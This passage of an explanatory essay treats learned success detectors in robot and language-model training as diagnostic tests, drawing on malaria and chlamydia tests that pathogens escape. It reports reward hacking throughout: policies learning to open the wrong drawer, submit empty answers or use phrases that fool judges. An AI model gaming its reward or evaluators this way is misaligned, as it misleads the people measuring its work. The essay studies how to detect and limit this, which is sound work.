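3. Draw one random sample from the accepted episodes and another from the rejected ones.
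4. Have someone label both samples by the same method, without seeing the verdicts, and note the type of each failure.
5. Estimate sensitivity, specificity and the true success rate, with the correction for partial labelling.
6. Compare the results with the limits, then continue, stop, or retrain the detector.

Suppose a run lasts 5,000 episodes, about as long as one in *CriticHack*, and the developer checks the detector after every 1,000. Labelling 100 acceptances and 100 rejections at each check takes 1,000 labels in total. At a minute per label, that is about 17 hours, compared with 83 hours to label every episode. The table shows three of the checks for the invented policy and detector from the worked example on reweighting.

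| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of 1,000 | 227 | 595 | 855 |
| Successes among 100 labelled acceptances | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Successes among 100 labelled rejections | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated true success rate | 20% | 48% | 68% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Estimated specificity (95% interval) | 94% (91–96) | 76% (68–82) | 44% (34–54) |

Exact reweighting doesn't change the predictive values, so the labels give the same results at every check. A developer who labelled only acceptances would find 79 successes in 100 each time and conclude that the detector had not got worse. The fall in specificity appears only when the labels are combined with the acceptance rate. Real training won't follow the reweighting formula exactly, but it can hide a change in the same way.

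A rule to stop training once the detector's specificity fell below 85% would have ended this run at the middle check, before the true success rate rose another 20 points. Limits on true success and on each type of failure seem better, because they are based on what the robot does. Youden's J, which drops from 0.83 to 0.43 in this example, then helps show whether more training is worthwhile.

Stopping early may not avoid the problem either. In *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures increased with the policy's distance from its starting point at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed their growth. A developer has to decide how many extra such failures are tolerable in return for more successes. The developer also needs enough labels to detect the increase. With 200 randomly chosen labels before training and 200 after, they would detect a rise from 14% to 25% about 80% of the time.

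Checking a detector more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can be as high as 23%. Requiring stronger evidence, so that each check has only a 1% chance, brings the total down to about 5%. Wan and colleagues also mention statistical tests that remain valid no matter when the person running them decides to stop.

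The right interval between checks is hard to predict. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs with a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. In another study, the reward began to diverge from actual success only near step 450. The acceptance rate takes no extra work to monitor, so a sudden jump in it is a good reason for an extra check. It can't replace the labels, because real improvement also raises it.

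True labels can also serve as rewards, but that takes many more of them. Egashira and colleagues trained models with deliberately faulty verifiers. When they used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, progress was delayed but no longer plateaued permanently. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that triggered false acceptances.

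### Measures for an optimized score

Wan and colleagues propose three measures for a detector whose scores a policy optimizes. One uses a panel of other detectors on which the policy never trained. The developer scores the first and last checkpoints with the training detector and with the panel, then calculates

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gain according to the training detector and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the gain according to the panel. If the training detector's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the panel's rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the panel confirms half of the gain. Wan and colleagues want developers to report both gains as well, because the ratio is unstable when $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is small.

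They interpret a ratio of one as full confirmation, but an entirely real gain can produce a lower ratio. If a detector gives yes-or-no verdicts and its error rates stay constant, its average reward rises by its J times the gain in true success. The ratio for an entirely real gain is therefore the panel's J divided by the training detector's J. If the panel's J is 0.60 and the training detector's is 0.84, the ratio is 0.71. Dividing the panel's gain and the training detector's gain by their respective J values, measured on the initial policy, would remove this distortion.

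A second measure, which checkpoint monitoring already provides, is the change in the detector's error between the first and last checkpoints, with both labeled the same way. For language models, Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend reporting false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with a true reward.

The remaining measure is the number of false positives that a deliberate search can find. Wan and colleagues say that no one in robotics has yet run such a search against a learned detector. In software, Gupta and Joshi report a program that searched for wrong code changes that would pass a benchmark's tests. It found them for 18.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts, so the result means little unless the researchers also report how hard they searched. A search that finds nothing is weak reassurance,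 since a policy learned to exploit one reward model that had resisted a standard kind of attack. For a robot in simulation, a developer could train a disposable policy with no penalty for straying and examine the behavior that the detector accepts.

### When detectors share a blind spot

A panel of detectors can expose an error only if its members don't all make it. *Robometer* and *RoboReward-8B* both reward opening the wrong drawer, so this otherwise natural pair would miss that error. On the initial policy's attempts, *RoboReward-8B* gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95. Its average over all attempts was 0.79, so other failures averaged about 0.72. If it scored the policies trained on *Robometer* in the same way, its average would rise by about 0.05, and just over half of that rise would come from wrong-object failures.

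Language models have shown the same weakness in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained on judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' answers also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Adding more judges may help little, since Kohli found that nine of them were worth about two independent votes.

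A panel is therefore more useful when it disagrees with the training detector. If it rejects many episodes that the training detector accepts, someone should review them. If it accepts them too, the gain may be real or the detectors may share a mistake, and finding out which requires labels.

### Guarantees that expire

Conformal prediction seems to avoid repeated labelling, because it uses one set of labelled episodes to guarantee an error rate. Suppose a developer scores 99 failures from the initial policy and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions above, below or between the other 99. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of wrongly accepting the failure is 5%, however bad the detector is.

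The guarantee requires the new failure and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. Training breaks this condition by making failures that score above the threshold more likely. If training makes accepted episodes 20 times as likely relative to rejected ones, as in the worked example, the share of failures accepted rises from 5% to 51%. Wan and colleagues conclude that conformal failure detection holds for a frozen policy but weakens for one trained against the detector.

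Online conformal methods adjust the threshold continuously, but they need a steady supply of new labels. Their guarantee also applies only over the long run, so a policy could learn a bad behavior before the threshold adjusts. Moving the threshold also can't fix a poor ranking. If the policy's failures and successes come to have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that rejects 95% of the failures will also reject about 95% of the successes.

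Thresholds can go out of date in medicine too, even though patients don't train against the test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first evaluated a Google mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found a shift in the data that required a new threshold.

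### A retrained detector is a new test

If monitoring shows that a policy has learned to fool the detector, adding those failures to the training data and retraining the detector can work. But the new version has errors of its own, which can't be located from measurements of the old one. In one language-model study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. However, a fresh search found new phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

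Some methods change the reward model throughout training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. To address this, it feeds information from inside the policy into the reward model, so that the reward adapts as the policy changes. The policy may then have no fixed reward model to exploit, but measured error rates soon go out of date, as they do with VICE. *VLAW* instead fine-tunes its detector only in the first round, on the policy's labelled attempts. Error rates measured after that round apply to one fixed detector, but the policy keeps changing.

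Updates raise the same problem for medical AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the software, which the Swedish trial used, with the newer version 2.1. The share of cancers found at screening that received the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one. The update therefore did better only on cancers that radiologists had already found, and the trial's results may not apply unchanged to the new version.

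American manufacturers generally need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time they significantly modify a device, according to the consultancy McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. If FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, however, the manufacturer can make the foreseeable changes covered by the plan without another submission. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

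A developer could write a similar plan before training a policy. It might allow changing the threshold or adding examples of failure, and require the new detector to pass a test on recent episodes not used to retrain it. The old and new versions should judge the same episodes, including the kinds of failure that the old one handled well, since fixing one mistake can introduce another. The developer should also restart the reward graph after each update, because a stricter detector will lower the average reward even if the policy is as good as before.

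## Where does the comparison with medicine break down?

The most serious objection to treating a success detector as a diagnostic test is that a policy in training changes in whatever way earns more acceptances, whereas patients don't look for ways to pass a blood test. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the test episodes, so if training makes a rare kind of failure common, values measured beforehand may be a very poor guide to the detector's accuracy on the trained policy.

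### Average cases and worst cases

Suppose the detector accepts a type of failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts. A batch of 512 episodes, the largest that Luo and colleagues used for their check before training, has a 60% chance of containing no example of it. A training run of 5,040 episodes would contain about five examples even if the policy stayed the same, and the learning algorithm would reinforce each one.

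Security researchers assume an attacker instead of relying on averages. A developer who did the same would search for failures that the detector accepts, regardless of how often they occur now. This seems closer to what training does, and it can expose a weakness that no reasonable number of random episodes would reveal. But almost any learned detector probably accepts some failures, so finding one doesn't show that a policy would learn to produce it. A search that edits pixels could also find videos that no robot could produce.

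The argument for ordinary sampling is that the failures that multiply are often common already. Wrong-object failures made up 14% of the initial policy's attempts in the drawer experiment, or 72 in a batch of 512. The reweighting formula also suggests a limit on how much rare failures can multiply when the reward is a yes-or-no verdict, because the ratio of accepted failures to accepted successes stays fixed. In the earlier worked example, the detector accepted 180 successes per 1,000 episodes, so a type of wrongly accepted failure that started at one per 1,000 episodes would stay at one for every 180 accepted successes.

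A rare failure can still come to dominate if real successes are just as rare, if a graded score ranks it above success, or if the network learns behaviour that the initial policy never showed. The nut-fitting policy, for example, had no successes. Sampling therefore seems adequate for a policy that already succeeds fairly often and trains on a pass/fail verdict. Searching for such failures matters much more for a policy that almost never succeeds or that trains on a graded score.

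### Malaria parasites that escape the test

Some medical tests do face a population that adapts, though it is made up of germs rather than patients. Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria look for histidine-rich protein 2 (HRP2), which the parasite releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the *hrp2* gene, so they don't make the protein. A person infected only with these parasites can test negative and go home untreated, and mosquitoes may then carry the parasites to other people. Meanwhile, treatment clears the parasites that the test detects.

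Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, tested 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near the country's borders. They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% (95% interval 8.5% to 11.1%) of falciparum cases because of the deletion. The figure was 1.1% in the Gambella region and 14.9% in Tigray. The problem was worse in Eritrea, where *Impact of seasonal variations in Plasmodium falciparum malaria transmission* cites a hospital in which 80.8% of samples in 2016 lacked both *hrp2* and *hrp3*, a related gene whose protein can also trigger the test.

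The parasites' DNA supports the idea that testing favoured the deletion. Over generations, reshuffling breaks up the stretch of DNA around a mutation, so a long stretch that is nearly identical in many parasites means the mutation spread recently. Feleke and colleagues found such a stretch, more than 143,000 letters long, beside the *hrp2* deletion. The DNA around *hrp3* deletions varied much more, which suggests those deletions are older or arose several times. Feleke and colleagues propose that treating people according to HRP2 tests then gave parasites without *hrp2* a strong advantage.

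The survey covered a single malaria season, so it couldn't track the deletion over time. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports earlier deletions, but Ethiopia had introduced rapid tests in 2004, so this doesn't show which came first. Testing also can't be the whole explanation for the deletion's spread. Rapid tests have never guided much treatment in South America, yet *Local variability in Pfhrp2 and Pfhrp3 gene deletions prevalence*, a meta-analysis, puts the prevalence of *hrp2* deletions at 35% in the Americas, compared with 9% in Africa and 3% in Asia, with very large differences between studies. Testing probably helped the deletion to spread, but Feleke and colleagues assume that other forces favour it too.

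This history supports both sides of the argument about sampling. An early survey could have found the deletion while it was still uncommon, much as a check of the initial policy's episodes can find a failure before it spreads. But *Modelling the epidemiology of malaria and spread of HRP2-negative Plasmodium falciparum* notes that researchers had known for many years of laboratory strains that survived without the gene. Someone who asked which genes the parasite could survive without would have found the test's weakness without testing any patients.

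The deletion spreads slowly compared with changes during robot training. Watson, Tran and colleagues (*Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, 2025) modelled how long it would take for the share of cases missed to grow from 1% to 5%. They call a region high-risk if that would take less than six years, and they expect it to take more than 40 years where malaria is most common. These timelines are very uncertain, mainly because estimates of malaria prevalence are. They also estimate that parasites without the gene contribute 3.6% less to new infections each day than ordinary ones, so the deletion spreads only where escaping treatment makes up for that disadvantage.

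The World Health Organization (WHO) published a standard survey method in 2018 and advises countries to change tests once deletions cause the current test to miss more than 5% of cases. Three countries had switched by the time of Watson and colleagues' study. Switching is difficult because 83 of the 85 falciparum tests that met WHO's criteria between 2013 and 2018 detect HRP2. The main alternative detects the enzyme LDH and is less sensitive.

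Watson and colleagues compare a test for both HRP2 and LDH to treatment with two drugs, since a parasite would need two genetic changes at once to escape. They also suggest using different tests in the same population, so that a parasite that escapes one test will probably meet a different one in the next patient. A developer could similarly alternate between two detectors or combine them, but the rule for combining them is reversed. A malaria test should be positive if it finds either protein, because parasites escape through false negatives, whereas a reward should require both detectors to accept the episode, because policies exploit false positives. Neither alternating nor combining detectors helps against a mistake that both make, as *Robometer* and *RoboReward-8B* did with the wrong drawer.

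### The Swedish chlamydia variant

Sweden provides cleaner evidence that a test can favour the strains it misses, because its counties used different tests. In 2006, researchers discovered a variant of the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* that lacked 377 letters of DNA. Tests from Abbott and Roche targeted the missing sequence, while a test from Becton Dickinson targeted another. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared the share of tests that were positive in the first half of each year.

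| Test used by the county | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Herrmann and colleagues then used additional tests to look for the variant in samples from 12 counties. The variant accounted for 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in the eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in the other four. The researchers cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006.

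The researchers doubted that missed diagnoses fully explained the variant's spread. In the county of Dalarna, the variant alone made up 64% of cases, whereas the whole group of strains it belongs to usually makes up about 40%. They suggested that the variant might have another advantage over ordinary strains. *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011), a later review, reports no difference in fitness between them in the laboratory. It attributes the rapid spread to failed diagnosis and to the variant's arrival in a group of people who passed on infections frequently.

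*Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* reports that after an unexpected 25% fall in chlamydia cases in Halland County, researchers retested samples with a method that looks for a different gene, and 13% were positive only by that method. Abbott and Roche both introduced tests with two targets in 2008.

The problem returned in 2019 with a different product, the Aptima Combo 2 test. A variant found in Finland had a single changed letter in the one chlamydia sequence that the test looked for. After an international alert, laboratories began retesting samples with borderline signals. Early estimates put the variant at 6% to 10% of positive samples in Finland, while *Prevalence of new variants of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* estimates that fewer than 0.003% of people tested in England had an escaping variant.

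The manufacturer added a second chlamydia target. Unemo, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity, specificity, inclusivity and exclusivity of the updated Aptima Combo 2 assay*, found that the new version detected all 170 samples containing escaping variants and 486 of 488 containing ordinary chlamydia. They recommend that laboratories use tests with two targets, investigate unexplained shifts in the share of positive results, and recheck collections of negative samples using a test with a different target.

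Rechecking transfers easily to robots. If a detector uses only a camera, for example, a developer could recheck a sample of accepted insertions with a force sensor. Watching for shifts in the share of positives transfers less well. Swedish laboratories expected about the same share each year, so a fall was suspicious, but a developer expects the share of accepted episodes to rise as the policy improves.

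### Predictions that change the outcome

Medicine also has models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

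The numbers below are invented and assume equal numbers of both kinds of patient.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 55% | 45% |
| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a model can get better at separating survivors from non-survivors because its use has killed patients it had predicted would die. They also show that a model whose predicted probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes.

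In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond to each warning and prevent the problem, the warnings look like false alarms, so the most useful model may appear the least accurate. The paper recommends randomly assigning hospitals or units to use a model or not and comparing patient outcomes, although such trials are slow and expensive.

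Unlike a model that predicts a patient's outcome, a success detector judges an episode that has already finished, so its verdict can't change whether that episode succeeded, only what the policy does next. The warning about accuracy still applies, since a detector's positive predictive value can hold steady while its specificity falls sharply. The risk from retraining applies even more closely. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, which leads doctors to deny them a form of life support. More of them die, and a model retrained on those deaths predicts 0%. A detector retrained on the episodes it had accepted, all labelled as successes, would likewise learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct.

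### What is easier for a detector

Developers have several advantages over medical researchers. In a simulator, they can read the true state for every episode with almost no effort. They can also repeat an attempt from the same starting conditions before and after training, as Luo and colleagues did, which is impossible with a patient's illness. With a real robot, a person can inspect every outcome without harming anyone, whereas a medical researcher often can't justify a biopsy or an angiogram for a patient who tested negative.

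Correcting a success detector is also faster than correcting a diagnostic test. A developer can change a threshold overnight and rescore every old recording. Ethiopia had far fewer options for changing its malaria tests. Feleke and colleagues reported in 2021 that only one suitable combination test without HRP2 was approved for purchase with money from the Global Fund, a major funder of malaria programmes. A developer can also discard a policy that has learned to fool the detector and return to an earlier version, while a health service has no comparable way to remove parasites that evade its tests.

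### What is harder

The spectrum of episodes can change within hours. When Liang and colleagues used *Robometer* to train a policy on a real robot, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes. If labeling a validation study takes a week, the results may describe a policy that no longer exists.

Success can also be harder to define than disease. In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer far enough, even if it also opened the upper one. They separately reported how often the robot opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Subtracting the wrong-object failures from that figure shows how many of the extra successes also involved opening the upper drawer. The changes below are in percentage points.

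| Reward | All successes | Successes that also opened the upper drawer | Successes without that fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +4.8 | +5.4 |
| Completion (control) | +13.9 | +3.4 | +10.5 |

Training on *Robometer* produced about half as much improvement as training on the simulator's measurement under the stricter definition, and almost three-quarters as much under the looser one. Neither definition is wrong, since someone who only wants the middle drawer open may not care about the other drawer.

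Medicine has arbitrary boundaries too, such as the blood glucose level that defines diabetes. Usher-Smith and colleagues showed that errors cluster around such boundaries. In robotics, this can be measured with the rules Wan and colleagues describe, which return a margin instead of just pass or fail. If a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table, closing it at 0.1 metres gives a positive margin and closing it at 0.3 metres gives a negative one. A developer with such margins could report the detector's error rate at different distances from the boundary, so that a reader with a stricter definition of success could estimate how much the difference matters. Reporting this wouldn't settle which definition to use, or help with a task like folding a towel neatly, where nobody has written a rule.

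### Does machine learning already have these ideas?

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still say that the medical vocabulary is unnecessary, because machine learning has names for the same problems. Covariate shift means the inputs a model receives have changed while the relation between input and correct answer has not. Hidden stratification means a good average conceals poor performance on an important subgroup. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

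The sceptic is right about much of this. Luo and colleagues discuss the wrong-drawer problem as hidden stratification, and their formula for splitting the AUROC between kinds of failure doesn't depend on medicine. Medical researchers described this kind of problem earlier, but that doesn't make their term more useful. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 1997 study of an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

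Machine learning's terms are sometimes more exact than medicine's. Let $x$ be the recording of an episode and $y$ its true outcome. A change in prevalence alone alters $p(y)$ and leaves $p(x\,|\,y)$ fixed, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Covariate shift alters $p(x)$ and leaves $p(y\,|\,x)$ fixed. Exact reweighting by a detector's score is a case of covariate shift, because the score depends only on the recording. The medical term "change of spectrum" covers any change in $p(x\,|\,y)$, whatever the cause. If the policy starts pushing connectors more gently, fewer may latch even though the videos look the same. This isn't covariate shift, because $p(y\,|\,x)$ has changed, and a correction based only on the videos will fail.

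The clinical literature mostly adds practical guidance that a developer wouldn't get from knowing about covariate shift, such as whether to keep episodes that timed out, whether the labeller may see the verdict, and how to correct for having labelled mainly acceptances. Medical researchers have worked out answers to these questions and have used hundreds of published studies to estimate the damage done by some of the mistakes. Success detectors are too new for such estimates. WHO's 5% rule is another useful example because it commits health authorities to a response before they see survey results.

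The clinical literature is little help in predicting which failures a policy will learn. The rule that predicted the growth of wrong-object failures came from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and studies of patients can't show how thoroughly to search for a detector's mistakes. Even medical guidance is incomplete for models that change what they measure. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.
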